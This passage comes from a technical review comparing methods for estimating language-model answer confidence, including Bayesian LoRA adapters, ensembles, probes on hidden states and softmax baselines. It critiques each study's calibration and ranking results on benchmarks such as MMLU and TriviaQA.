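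### Time and memory

Laplace-LoRA adds little to the memory and time needed for fine-tuning. Memory use rose by about 1% to 5%, for example from 8.34 to 8.43 gigabytes on the small WinoGrande set. Training took 2% to 14% longer, but this included computing the curvature ten times. Yang and colleagues estimate an overhead of about 1% if the curvature is computed once.

The Laplace-LoRA paper doesn't report the time per prediction. For a four-option question, the method needs one forward pass and four backward passes, one for each option's gradient. If a backward pass through mostly frozen weights takes about as long as a forward pass, Laplace-LoRA needs roughly as much computation per question as running five adapters.

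An ensemble multiplies the training time by the number of adapters but needs little storage. One of Balabanov and Linander's adapters takes about 7 megabytes at two bytes per weight, and all the adapters can share one frozen model.

### Ensembles and variational adapters

Balabanov and Linander train each adapter from different random starting values and treat the trained adapters as draws from the posterior. Their prior is centred on the pretrained weights and penalises the size of the product $\mathbf B\mathbf A$, whereas Laplace-LoRA's prior covers $\mathbf A$ and $\mathbf B$ separately. Doubling $\mathbf B$ and halving $\mathbf A$ would leave the model unchanged but change its probability under Laplace-LoRA's prior, which is hard to justify if the prior is supposed to describe beliefs about the model.

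In Balabanov and Linander's experiments, five adapters had nearly the same loss as twenty. The ensemble also degraded much less than a single adapter when training continued for too long. This looks better than the result for Yang and colleagues' three adapters, but the training differed. Balabanov and Linander used a learning rate ten times lower and penalised large changes to the weights, so each adapter was probably less overfitted. They didn't compare their ensemble with temperature scaling or Laplace-LoRA.

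They argue that several separate solutions approximate the posterior better than one Gaussian around a single solution. They suggest that Laplace-LoRA's good calibration on new tasks may indicate a poor approximation, because nearly exact posteriors for smaller networks were badly calibrated on unfamiliar data. Even if that is true, it is a better argument against aiming for an exact posterior than against Laplace-LoRA, because someone who wants to know whether an answer is wrong has no reason to prefer a more faithful posterior if its probabilities are less accurate.

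With an ensemble, we can also measure how much the members disagree, using the mutual information between the answer and the weights. After too much training, most of the wrong answers on CommonsenseQA had high mutual information, so Balabanov and Linander suggest using it to filter out errors. They show this pattern in histograms but don't compare the method with filtering by softmax probability.

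BLoB, which Yibin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns the spread of the weights during fine-tuning, so it requires a modified training run. It gives each weight in $\mathbf A$ a mean and a variance, keeps a single value for each weight in $\mathbf B$, and trains them all together with a variational objective like the one for variational last layers. The mean can therefore move towards regions where nearby weights also fit well, whereas Laplace-LoRA fixes its mean at the weights where ordinary training stopped.

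Members of the same group later proposed training-free Bayesianization, which works on an already trained adapter. It adds Gaussian noise to the adapter's weights and searches for the largest amount that keeps performance on a small set of questions within a chosen tolerance. Like temperature scaling, it has essentially one number to set. Both BLoB and training-free Bayesianization need a pass through the model for every set of weights they draw, unless only the mean weights are used.

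### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has many small networks, called experts, in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies the Laplace approximation to the second weight matrix of each expert, so the method needs no adapters. Both curvature factors are large here, and the method compresses them by keeping ten directions of each, which reduces the main calculation to a 100 × 100 matrix per expert.

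One paper reports better calibration than Laplace-LoRA on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE-16B, but its numbers are hard to trust. Nearly all its baseline results for Qwen1.5-MoE are identical to Yang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B, often down to the standard deviations. Two different models would not produce the same figures, so the table seems to compare the new method on Qwen1.5-MoE with baselines run on Llama-2-7B.

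The main exceptions favour the new method, Bayesian Mixture of Experts. Dialameh and colleagues give Laplace-LoRA an ECE of 0.052 on the small WinoGrande set and 0.094 on ARC-Challenge, where Yang and colleagues reported 0.021 and 0.074. Bayesian Mixture of Experts scored 0.031 and 0.075, which is worse than the original Laplace-LoRA figures on both tasks. The method may still work, but it needs a test in which every competing method runs on the same model.

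### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Yang and colleagues also tested the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA with questions from ARC and MMLU, without further training. ARC is fairly similar to OpenBookQA. The MMLU questions, on computer science, engineering, law and health, are less similar, and accuracy on them fell to about 43%. In this table, the temperature and the Laplace priors were fitted to held-out OpenBookQA questions, and the figures are averages over the two ARC sets and the four MMLU subjects.

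| Method | ECE, ARC | NLL, ARC | ECE, MMLU | NLL, MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.104 | 0.82 | 0.236 | 1.53 |
| Recent checkpoints averaged | 0.053 | 0.74 | 0.192 | 1.41 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.78 | 0.182 | 1.41 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.057 | 0.76 | 0.141 | 1.34 |
| Laplace, all layers | 0.043 | 0.74 | 0.172 | 1.39 |

The all-layer version still did better than temperature scaling on ARC, but averaging checkpoints from a single training run did about as well as the all-layer version on NLL. On MMLU, the last-layer version did best, mainly because of the law questions. These differences are uncertain. Temperature scaling's ECE on the MMLU subjects had standard deviations of about 0.05 to 0.06 between runs. The paper lists standard deviations of zero for both Laplace versions, which suggests that each was run only once on the new tasks.

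None of these methods made the probabilities reliable on MMLU. Giving each of the four options a probability of 0.25 results in an NLL of 1.39, and all-layer Laplace did no better than that, even though the model answered correctly much more often than chance. When Yang and colleagues used the model evidence to set the prior instead, all-layer Laplace reduced the NLL from 2.08 to 1.54, which is still worse than equal probabilities.

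Balabanov and Linander also tested their CommonsenseQA ensemble on MMLU. On science and technology questions, many wrong answers had high entropy but low mutual information. The five adapters gave similar probabilities, spread over several options, so a filter based on their disagreement would have missed these errors, while the entropy of the averaged probabilities could have flagged them.

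## Do probes and Bayesian readouts beat softmax on the same questions?

Two studies compare their estimators with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on the same multiple-choice answers from the same models, so differences in accuracy or grading can't explain the results. Dakhmouche and colleagues tested the Bayesian Linear Lens, and Eusebi and colleagues tested a probe that tracks how a model's internal vector builds up from layer to layer. Both estimators ranked answers better than MSP for most models, but the size of the gain varies widely, and the Bayesian part of the Bayesian Linear Lens seems to contribute nothing to it.

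### Two predictions for every layer

The Bayesian Linear Lens starts from the idea that layers behave differently when a model answers wrongly. Dakhmouche and colleagues cite interpretability research suggesting that many layers do little when a model makes something up, which would make each hidden state easy to predict from the one before. Write $h^{(l,i)}$ for the $i$th number in the hidden state after layer $l$. The lens predicts the change that the layer makes to it:

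$$y^{(l,i)} = h^{(l,i)} - h^{(l-1,i)}$$

The method has five steps.

1. Run the model on the 99,842 MMLU training questions and separate the right answers from the wrong ones.
2. Compress each hidden state to 16 numbers, keeping the directions in which hidden states vary most.
3. For every number in every layer, fit one Bayesian linear regression to the right answers and another to the wrong ones. Both predict the change from the compressed previous hidden state.
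4. For a new answer, work out how probable the actual change is under each regression, and take the logarithm of the ratio:

$$r^{(l,i)} = \ln\frac{p\big(y^{(l,i)}\mid h^{(l-1)},\ \text{right}\big)}{p\big(y^{(l,i)}\mid h^{(l-1)},\ \text{wrong}\big)}$$

5. Keep the 100 ratios that best separate right answers from wrong ones, and train a sparse logistic regression on them to predict correctness.

Suppose the regression for right answers predicts a change of 0.2, the one for wrong answers predicts 0.6, and both have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the actual change is 0.3, the log ratio is 1, so the change is 2.7 times as probable under the regression for right answers. Llama-3.1-8B has almost 127,000 such ratios, and the final classifier uses at most 100 of them.

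Dakhmouche and colleagues also tried versions that use the log probability under only one of the regressions, and versions that average the hidden states over the question and the answer.

The final classifier needs its own labels. Dakhmouche and colleagues trained and tested it on MMLU's 14,042 test questions by five-fold cross-validation, each time training on about 11,200 questions and scoring the rest. No question is in both parts, so the scores are a fair guide to performance on other MMLU questions. But the classifier trains and is tested on the same exam subjects, so it can learn which subjects the model tends to get wrong. If the choice of the best 100 ratios also used labels from the held-out questions, the scores are slightly too high.

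### The gain depends on the model

For the lens, the paper's main table reports the AUROC of a small logistic regression that combines the lens's score with MSP. The appendix also gives the AUROC of the lens alone. This table shows the best version of each method.

| Model | MSP | Lens alone | Lens and MSP | Raw activations and MSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8089 | 0.8075 | 0.8119 | 0.8112 |
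| Qwen3-8B | 0.6498 | 0.8273 | 0.8291 | 0.8289 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.7905 | 0.7903 | 0.7956 | 0.7947 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.7430 | 0.7654 | 0.7700 | 0.7694 |

For Llama, the combination correctly ranks three more pairs out of every 1,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. This gain is statistically significant in Dakhmouche and colleagues' test, but very small given that it took about 111,000 labelled answers. The gain for Ministral is not significant. Without MSP as an input, the lens does slightly worse than MSP on both models, and none of the probes they tried on Llama beats MSP alone. The lens's score and MSP correlate at 0.91 on Llama, so they mostly mark the same answers as doubtful.

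Dakhmouche and colleagues describe their results as "consistent improvement over state-of-the-art baselines". The combined score is higher than MSP on all four models, but almost all of the improvement is on SmolLM3 and especially Qwen3.

Qwen3's MSP has an unusually low AUROC of 0.65, while the other three models score between 0.74 and 0.81. The logits come directly from the final hidden state, and a simple probe on the activations reached 0.83, so the information was in the model but may have been lost in the softmax. If most of Qwen3's top probabilities are extremely close to 1, rounding can make them equal even though the logits still differ. The prompt may also have contributed, because Qwen3 had to fill in an answer field while the other models completed a plain sentence. The gap between the top two logits would be a quick test of the rounding explanation, but the comparison includes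 neither that gap nor entropy. The gain of 0.179 therefore shows that a probe can improve on a bad MSP, but a better softmax score might have done the same.

### What the Bayesian part adds

According to the paper's abstract, the improvement comes from a principled Bayesian approach. The appendix includes tests of this claim using two simpler methods. One replaces the Bayesian regressions with ordinary regressions on the same 16 inputs. The other ignores the previous hidden state and fits two fixed Gaussians to each change, one for right answers and one for wrong ones.

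| Best version, combined with MSP | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian regression | 0.8119 | 0.8291 | 0.7956 | 0.7700 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.8124 | 0.8297 | 0.7954 | 0.7723 |
| Fixed Gaussians | 0.8121 | 0.8292 | 0.7966 | 0.7725 |

The Bayesian version is not the best on any model, but the differences are too small to matter. Before being combined with MSP, Bayesian and ordinary regression differ by at most 0.0022 in AUROC across four models and six versions of each. Dakhmouche and colleagues call the good results of the non-Bayesian methods surprising.

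The size of the training set probably explains these results, although the paper doesn't test this. Each regression has only 17 weights, one for each of the 16 inputs and a constant. Suppose a model gets 60,000 training questions right and 40,000 wrong. For the regression on wrong answers, uncertainty about the weights then increases the variance of a typical prediction by about 17/40,000, or 0.04%. The rest of the variance is noise around the regression line, which an ordinary regression also estimates. The Bayesian and ordinary regressions therefore assign almost the same probability to every change.

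A posterior could matter more with a few hundred labelled answers, or with thousands of inputs instead of 16. Even then, this method would not give a distribution over the probability that an answer is correct, because the final classifier has a single value for each weight.

### Calibration after isotonic regression

Most of the lens's large calibration advantage over the raw MSP comes from its access to correctness labels. Dakhmouche and colleagues also recalibrated every score with isotonic regression, which fits the MSP to those labels too. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the lens that uses the ratio at the answer token.

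| Model | MSP, raw | Lens, raw | MSP, recalibrated | Lens, recalibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.124 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.196 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.025 |

After recalibration, the MSP has the lowest ECE of all the methods in the paper on every model except Llama, where one of the fixed-Gaussian versions has the lowest, at 0.021. Each fold has about 2,800 test answers, and with ten bins even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of around 0.02. All the recalibrated scores are about as good as this test can measure, so the ranking doesn't show that the MSP is the best calibrated.

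Qwen3's MSP has the lowest ECE in the table after recalibration, and it is still by far the worst at ranking answers.

### The path to an answer

Eusebi and colleagues suspected that two answers could end in similar hidden states and have equally high MSPs, but reach them in different ways. In each layer, an MLP block adds a vector to the hidden state. They recorded this vector, $\mathbf m_\ell$, at the last token of the prompt for every layer $\ell$, and added the vectors up:

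$$\mathbf s_\ell = \sum_{k\le\ell}\mathbf m_k$$

These running sums form a path that ends at $\mathbf s_L$ after the last layer $L$. The path leaves out what the attention blocks add, so it differs from the hidden state.

The features describe the shape of the path at each layer. The main ones are these.

| Feature | Formula | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative update magnitude | $\lVert\mathbf m_\ell\rVert$ divided by its average over layers | How large this layer's step is |
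| Cumulative path fraction | Length of the path so far divided by its total length | How early the model does most of its work |
| Consecutive cosine | $\cos(\mathbf m_{\ell-1},\mathbf m_\ell)$ | Whether two steps in a row have the same direction |
| Update-state alignment | $\cos(\mathbf m_\ell,\mathbf s_{\ell-1})$ | Whether the step continues or reverses the path so far |
| Direction to final | $\cos(\mathbf s_\ell,\mathbf s_L)$ | Whether the running sum already points towards the endpoint |
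| Update to final | $\cos(\mathbf m_\ell,\mathbf s_L)$ | Whether this step points towards the endpoint |
| Cumulative coherence | $\lVert\mathbf s_\ell\rVert / \sum_{k\le\ell}\lVert\mathbf m_k\rVert$ | How straight the path is, with 1 for a straight line |

Suppose a model has three layers and its vectors have two dimensions. The path for one answer has three steps of (1, 0), and the path for another has steps of (2, 2), (2, −2) and (−1, 0). Both end at (3, 0), but the first path has a coherence of 1 and the second has a coherence of 0.45. The second path's last step points in the opposite direction to the endpoint vector, so its update to final is −1.

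Eusebi and colleagues count eleven features, but the remaining four add little. One is numerically identical to update to final, another is 1 minus the consecutive cosine, and the other two are simple functions of update to final. However, the probe uses the features at every layer, both alone and multiplied by the MSP, so it has 640 inputs for a 32-layer model, far more than the paper's phrase "only eleven scalar features" suggests. Multiplying by the MSP lets the probe treat a sharp turn in the path as a stronger sign of error when the model is confident.

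The probe is a sparse logistic regression. Each of the five datasets has 10,000 four-option questions, split into 6,500 for training, 1,500 for choosing the regularisation and 2,000 for testing. The datasets are MMLU, CosmosQA, HellaSwag, HaluDial (choosing a reply in a dialogue) and HaluSum (choosing a summary of a document). The nine models come from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families and have 3 to 72 billion parameters.

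### Lower AURC in 41 of 45 cases

The trajectory probe had a lower AURC than the MSP in 41 of the 45 model-dataset combinations, and in the other four its AURC was higher by at most 0.002. Eusebi and colleagues also trained a dense probe, a small neural network that takes the full hidden states of all layers as input. Reductions in the table are relative to the MSP.

| Dataset | Trajectory probe beats MSP | Median AURC reduction, trajectory | Median AURC reduction, dense | Dense probe beats trajectory probe |
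| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 8 of 9 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 5 of 9 |
| CosmosQA | 6 of 9 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 6 of 9 |
| HellaSwag | 9 of 9 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 6 of 9 |
| HaluDial | 9 of 9 | 0.054 | 0.091 | 9 of 9 |
| HaluSum | 9 of 9 | 0.165 | 0.230 | 9 of 9 |

The gains on HaluSum are large enough to matter in practice. For Qwen2.5-72B, AURC, the average error rate among retained answers, fell by about two thirds, from 0.256 to 0.088. On CosmosQA, MSP already had a low AURC for most models, so there was little to gain.

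Eusebi and colleagues write that the trajectory probe matches or beats the dense probe in 24 cases, where "matches", by their figures, means an AURC no more than 0.01 higher. The dense probe was strictly better in 35 of 45 cases, tied in one, and beat the MSP in 44. The trajectory probe's advantage is its interpretable inputs. Even without using the MSP, it had a lower AURC than the MSP in 35 cases, so the shape of the path contains information about errors.

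The gains tended to be larger where the MSP did worse, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between the MSP's AURC and the reduction in AURC. The paper describes this as a relation with miscalibration, although AURC measures ranking, not calibration. Part of the correlation is also automatic, because the reduction is calculated from the MSP's AURC and a model with more errors leaves more room for improvement.

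Some of the baselines look suspiciously weak. On MMLU, the MSP of Llama-3.2-3B had an AURC of 0.505, so either the model got more than half of the questions wrong or its MSP ranked them worse than chance. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, which allows a rough comparison. Dakhmouche and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.809 for its MSP. That would correspond to an AURC of about 0.15 if the model answered two thirds of the questions correctly and its scores were roughly normally distributed. Eusebi and colleagues report an AURC of 0.265 for the MSP and 0.227 for their probe. Their prompt gave only the question, the options and the word "Answer:", which may have lowered the accuracy, the quality of the MSP or both.

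Position bias could explain part of the dense probe's lead on HaluSum. If a model tends to answer "A" when the four summaries are hard to tell apart, its "A" answers will be wrong more often than its MSP implies. A dense probe can detect which letter the model is about to output. Trajectory features mostly lack this information because they record the angles between vectors, not the directions themselves. A baseline that combines the MSP with the chosen letter would show how much of the lead comes from position bias.

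In another analysis, Eusebi and colleagues divided the answers into groups with similar MSPs. Within most groups, the MSP's AUROC was 0.5 to 0.6, and the probe did better. This confirms that the probe adds information, but the MSP's AUROC within these groups doesn't measure how bad it is overall, because any score looks close to random when it is tested only on answers with nearly equal values of that score.

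Their explanations of why models make errors are less convincing than the ranking results. They attribute errors on HaluSum to committing to an answer too early, but they also note that in the probe for Qwen2.5-14B, early alignment with the endpoint lowered the predicted chance of error. Several features are also nearly identical, so the regression can divide the weight between them in many ways without changing its predictions.

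### TriviaQA without a softmax baseline

For free text, Dakhmouche and colleagues used a simpler probe, without the Bayesian regressions, to save memory and computation. The model answers a TriviaQA question and then judges whether its answer is correct. A sparse classifier predicts correctness from the model's activations during this process. They compared the probe with semantic entropy and with two versions of P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true. One version, P(True)-10, presumably shows the model ten of its sampled answers first.

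| AUROC on TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 0.771 | 0.744 | 0.815 | 0.827 |
| P(True)-10 | 0.759 | 0.719 | 0.782 | 0.824 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.829 | 0.791 | 0.835 | 0.813 |
| Probe | 0.877 | 0.896 | 0.884 | 0.871 |

The probe leads the next best method by 0.04 to 0.05 on three models and by 0.105 on Qwen3. But the comparison leaves out sequence probability and the probability of the tokens that contain the answer. Orgad and colleagues found that using the lowest probability among those tokens scored within 0.04 of a probe for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, so a similar baseline might remove much of the lead here. The probe is also the only method in the table that trains on correctness labels.

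The P(True) scores may be too low as well. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the default P(True) estimator in the LM-Polygraph library. Its prompt offers the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the estimator uses the probability that the reply starts with "True". The three Qwen3 models they tested would have started their replies with "(A" or "(B" instead, so they gave "True" and "False" together a typical probability of less than one in ten million. On 500 TriviaQA questions, the estimator's average AUROC was 0.473, slightly worse than guessing.

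They fixed P(True) by starting the model's reply with "The possible answer is (" and comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B", which raised the average AUROC to 0.868. Qwen3-8B scored about 0.865 with this fix, while Dakhmouche and colleagues report 0.744 for P(True) on the same model. The two teams used different questions and grading, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but a better prompt could plausibly close much of the gap between 0.744 and the probe's 0.896.

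### Getting the softmax baseline right

The same problem can affect the MSP on multiple-choice questions. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes models that begin with a phrase such as "I believe the answer is A" when the evaluator expects a letter. The evaluator then measures the probabilities of the four letters where the model was about to write "I". The remedy is to write the start of the reply for the model so that the letter comes next.

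Rescaling the option probabilities to sum to one hides this error, because even tiny probabilities then form an ordinary-looking distribution. Accuracy may not reveal it either. In one test, Guo and colleagues scored the letters with a leading space, although Qwen3-4B would have output them without one. The typical total probability of the spaced letters was below one in 100 billion, yet the model's choices stayed the same for 96% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 72.1% to 69.6%.

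Guo and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the unscaled probabilities of the options, checking which token is most likely overall, and looking at what the model writes next. Evaluators also need to check that the options begin with different tokens. If every option starts with the same space token, their first-token scores are identical even when the total is high.

These checks don't guarantee a good score, so a repaired estimator still needs to be tested against correctness labels. The repaired P(True) reached an average AUROC of only 0.632 on MMLU for the Qwen3 models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct it did slightly worse than the original (0.597 against 0.659), though the difference could be due to chance.

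### Equal labels and combined scores

A probe trains on thousands of correctness labels, so the softmax baseline should be trained on the same labels. For calibration, isotonic regression or Platt scaling is enough. For ranking, the baseline has to combine several softmax scores, such as the MSP, the margin and the entropy, in a small classifier. Adding the chosen letter and the question text would account for position bias and for subjects the model often gets wrong. If a probe still improves on this baseline, the activations contain information about correctness that these simpler features don't provide.

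Li, Ma and Wang made this kind of comparison in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), using about 1,750 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Their baseline combines five classifiers, which use the chosen letter, the lengths and wording of the options, the text of the chosen option, the question, and a set of scores that includes the margin, the entropy and the agreement between sampled answers. They added a sixth classifier that uses a single hidden state from about 70% of the way through the layers. They trained all six on the same labels and data splits.

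| AUROC | Baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full reply added to the baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

For Qwen, the hidden state alone beats the baseline by only 0.009, but combining it with the baseline raises the gain to 0.029 because the two catch partly different errors. The combination has its own column because comparing only the separate scores would miss most of this gain.

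By contrast, Qwen's hidden state added little to the baseline on a free-text task, where the models had to name entries in security catalogues and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an invented identifier. The hidden state had an AUROC of 0.944 alone, but adding it to the baseline raised AUROC from 0.989 to 0.991. The identifiers alone gave 0.983.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain of 0.039 is far larger than the 0.003 that Dakhmouche and colleagues found on MMLU with the same model. The MSP alone reached 0.809 in their test, while Li and colleagues' full baseline reached 0.769. In the cybersecurity test, Llama typically wrote explanations instead of only a letter, so its letter probabilities may have been less informative. The prompt is only one possible reason for the larger gain, because the subject and the two teams' probe training also differ.

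A fair test also requires a reasonable classifier for the probe. When Li and colleagues replaced logistic regression on Qwen's hidden state with a small neural network, the gain fell from 0.029 to 0.0045, and its confidence interval included zero. The larger classifier probably overfitted because it had only about 1,400 training answers.

| Condition | Dakhmouche and colleagues, MMLU | Eusebi and colleagues | Li and colleagues, multiple choice |
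| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled answers for the probe | About 111,000 | 8,000 per dataset | About 1,400 |
| Softmax scores fitted to the same labels | Only for calibration | No | Yes |
| Margin and entropy in the baseline | No | No | Yes |
| Gain from combining scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration tested | Yes | No | No |

Small gains also need a confidence interval for the difference between the scores. On Ministral, the AUROC of the combined lens had a standard deviation of 0.011 between folds, twice the size of its gain over the MSP. Much of that variation affects both scores equally, because errors are easier to spot in some folds than in others. To account for this, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the questions and computed both AUROCs on each. Their interval for Llama's gain of 0.039 runs from 0.026 to 0.052, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in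 which questions were chosen.

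## Do the estimates survive a change of task?

Dakhmouche, Eusebi, Li and their colleagues all trained and tested each probe on the same kind of question. In practice, people will use a probe on questions that nobody has labelled. Probes trained on trivia tend to keep working on other short factual questions but lose much of their accuracy on other types of task. On claims taken from longer texts, a softmax score, which needs no training, does about as well as these probes.

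### Nineteen feature sets with the same training

Papers on probes often change the features, labels and classifier together, so it's hard to tell which change helped. Srey and colleagues kept the training procedure fixed and compared 19 sets of features from five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They used seven datasets: three with short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), two with yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and two with multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA and ARC). They took about 1,000 questions from each dataset, using 80% for training and the rest for testing.

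The features come from hidden states, output probabilities, attention patterns, or combinations of these. One attention feature, the lookback ratio, measures how much each attention head looks back at the question rather than at the answer so far. "Internal variance" compresses a whole answer into three numbers. The first is the circular variance, which measures how much the layers' hidden states differ in direction:

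$$1-\left\lVert\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\frac{\bar{\mathbf h}_l}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf h}_l\rVert}\right\rVert$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf h}_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, averaged over the answer's tokens, and $l=0$ is the input to the first layer. The circular variance is 0 if all these vectors point in the same direction, and 0.29 for two vectors at right angles. The second number, the covariance determinant, grows as the layers' hidden states become larger and less alike. The third is the entropy of the output probabilities.

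Every row in this table is a trained linear probe, including the rows for MSP and entropy.

| Features | Inputs to the probe | AUROC, same dataset | ECE, same dataset | AUROC, same task type | AUROC, other task type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average hidden state | 4,096 | 0.828 | 0.227 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last hidden state | 4,096 | 0.819 | 0.216 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | One per attention head | 0.824 | 0.208 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
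| Ten highest token probabilities | 10 | 0.753 | 0.185 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Internal variance | 3 | 0.756 | 0.154 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Covariance determinant | 1 | 0.529 | 0.298 | 0.717 | 0.661 |
| MSP | 1 | 0.572 | 0.282 | 0.585 | 0.571 |
| Entropy | 1 | 0.583 | 0.326 | 0.389 | 0.421 |

(The two same-dataset columns are averages over all five models. The last two columns are for Qwen-3-8B only, so small differences between the two halves mean little.)

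When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, simple averages of hidden states worked as well as anything more elaborate. Two summaries of how the hidden state changes across layers, broadly similar to Eusebi and colleagues' trajectory features, scored only 0.53 and 0.55.

Srey and colleagues use a weak MSP baseline. They average the top token probability over the whole reply, so in "Answer: B" the letter gets the same weight as the colon. Training a linear probe on that average can't improve the ranking, because with one input the probe can only keep the order of the answers or reverse it. Dakhmouche and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.65 for Qwen3-8B's MSP on MMLU, and even that was unusually low.

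The calibration errors are surprisingly large for probes trained on labels from the same dataset. The Bayesian Linear Lens had an ECE of about 0.03. Some of the error is noise, because each test set has only about 200 answers, but the stopping rule may matter more. Training ends when the validation AUROC stops improving, which for a probe with one input happens as soon as its weight has the right sign. At that point, the probe's probabilities may not yet match how often the model is right. Recalibration could therefore change the entire ranking by ECE.

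### Larger probes, prompts and graders

Srey and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with two small neural networks. These improved results for the weaker features but made little difference for hidden states and attention, and they generally transferred less well to other datasets, probably because they used their extra capacity to fit patterns specific to the training dataset.

The prompt also affected how well the probes worked. Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions directly, after one sentence of reasoning, or after reasoning step by step. Probes generally did worst after one sentence of reasoning, although the models' accuracy didn't fall. Step-by-step reasoning recovered some of the loss. On a set of competition mathematics problems, reasoning helped Gemma answer correctly and also helped the probes detect its errors, so the advice to ask for direct answers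 doesn't always hold.

One possible reason for the loss is that averaging features over a long reply dilutes the signal from the few tokens that matter. In a test of this explanation, averaging over just the answer tokens improved some hidden-state features but made several probability features much worse, so dilution explains only part of the loss.

They also had a person check 100 answers from each of the three short-answer datasets. ROUGE-L matched the person's judgment on 85% of the TriviaQA answers but only 55% of the SciQ answers, little better than chance. The Gemini judge matched it on 98% and 94%, respectively. This supports their finding that judge labels produce the best probes, although the same judge also graded the test answers, which gives those probes a small advantage.

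### From one benchmark to another

Training on one of the seven datasets and testing on another gives 42 pairs. Ten stay within a task type, such as TriviaQA to SciQ, and 32 cross types, such as TriviaQA to BoolQ. Probes on hidden states lost little within a type but fell from about 0.80 to between 0.60 and 0.64 across types. The lookback ratio was the best feature within a type but nearly useless across types. The ratio probably depends on the layout of the prompt, which differs a lot between a short trivia question and a BoolQ question with a whole passage.

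Internal variance hardly changed, from 0.760 within a type to 0.746 across types. A probe with three inputs can fit few of the peculiarities of one dataset. However, Srey and colleagues ran the transfer tests with only one random seed. When they repeated the tests on Gemma, the ranking of the features changed substantially. Compressed features still tended to transfer better than raw activations, but no feature was best on both models.

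A probe with a single input can also fail by learning the wrong sign for that input. Entropy's AUROC of 0.389 is worse than guessing, which means that probes often learned from one dataset that high entropy indicates a right answer and then applied this to another. An untrained entropy score avoids this because its user decides in advance that high entropy means doubt. The covariance determinant seems to benefit from the same instability. It did better on new datasets than on the one its probe was trained on, but the researchers warn against reading this as a real improvement, because a probe trained elsewhere may have happened to learn the right sign.

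An estimate can still rank answers well on a new task but be poorly calibrated. If a model answers 90% of the training questions correctly but only 50% of the new ones, a probe may rank the new answers well but be overconfident about most of them. Srey and colleagues found that the features with the best AUROC under transfer weren't necessarily the best calibrated, and that some of the smaller feature sets stayed comparatively stable. Bayesian adapters have a similar problem. Laplace-LoRA improved calibration on new tasks, but its probabilities on MMLU were still unreliable.

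### From short answers to claims in longer texts

A harder test is to train probes on short answers and use them to find errors in longer texts. Srey and colleagues asked three models to write about 500 subjects, including people, books and cities. Gemini split the texts into single factual claims, and GPT-5.4-Mini marked each claim right or wrong. The researchers compared probes trained on about 7,000 short answers from all seven benchmarks with probes trained on 256 claims from biographies. The MSP, entropy and semantic entropy in this table are untrained.

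| Score | Training labels | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | None | 0.668 | 0.597 | 0.646 |
| Entropy | None | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | None | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| Last hidden state | 256 biography claims | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Internal variance | 256 biography claims | 0.641 | 0.584 | 0.661 |
| Last hidden state | 7,000 short answers | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
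| Internal variance | 7,000 short answers | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |

(Average AUROC over eight sets of claims that none of the probes had trained on, with standard errors of about 0.01.)

Probes on raw hidden states did worse than untrained MSP on all three models, whichever labels they were trained on. Internal variance probes trained on the benchmarks did much better than the hidden-state probes on Qwen and Llama. But entropy is one of their three inputs and needs no labels, and training on 7,000 labels never produced a better score than entropy alone. The researchers call their pretrained probes "competitive" with untrained methods, which is fair but gives little reason to use them.

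On biographies like those in its training set, the hidden-state probe beat MSP for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.782 against 0.657. On a second set of biographies, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.647 and MSP's rose to 0.677. The second set covered different people, and its prompt asked for "a bio" instead of "a paragraph bio". The judge also had reference texts for the first set but not for the second. It marked 33% of Qwen's claims correct in the first set and 67% in the second. Some of the probe's decline may therefore come from the change in grading rather than from the new subjects.

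### Do different tasks share a direction?

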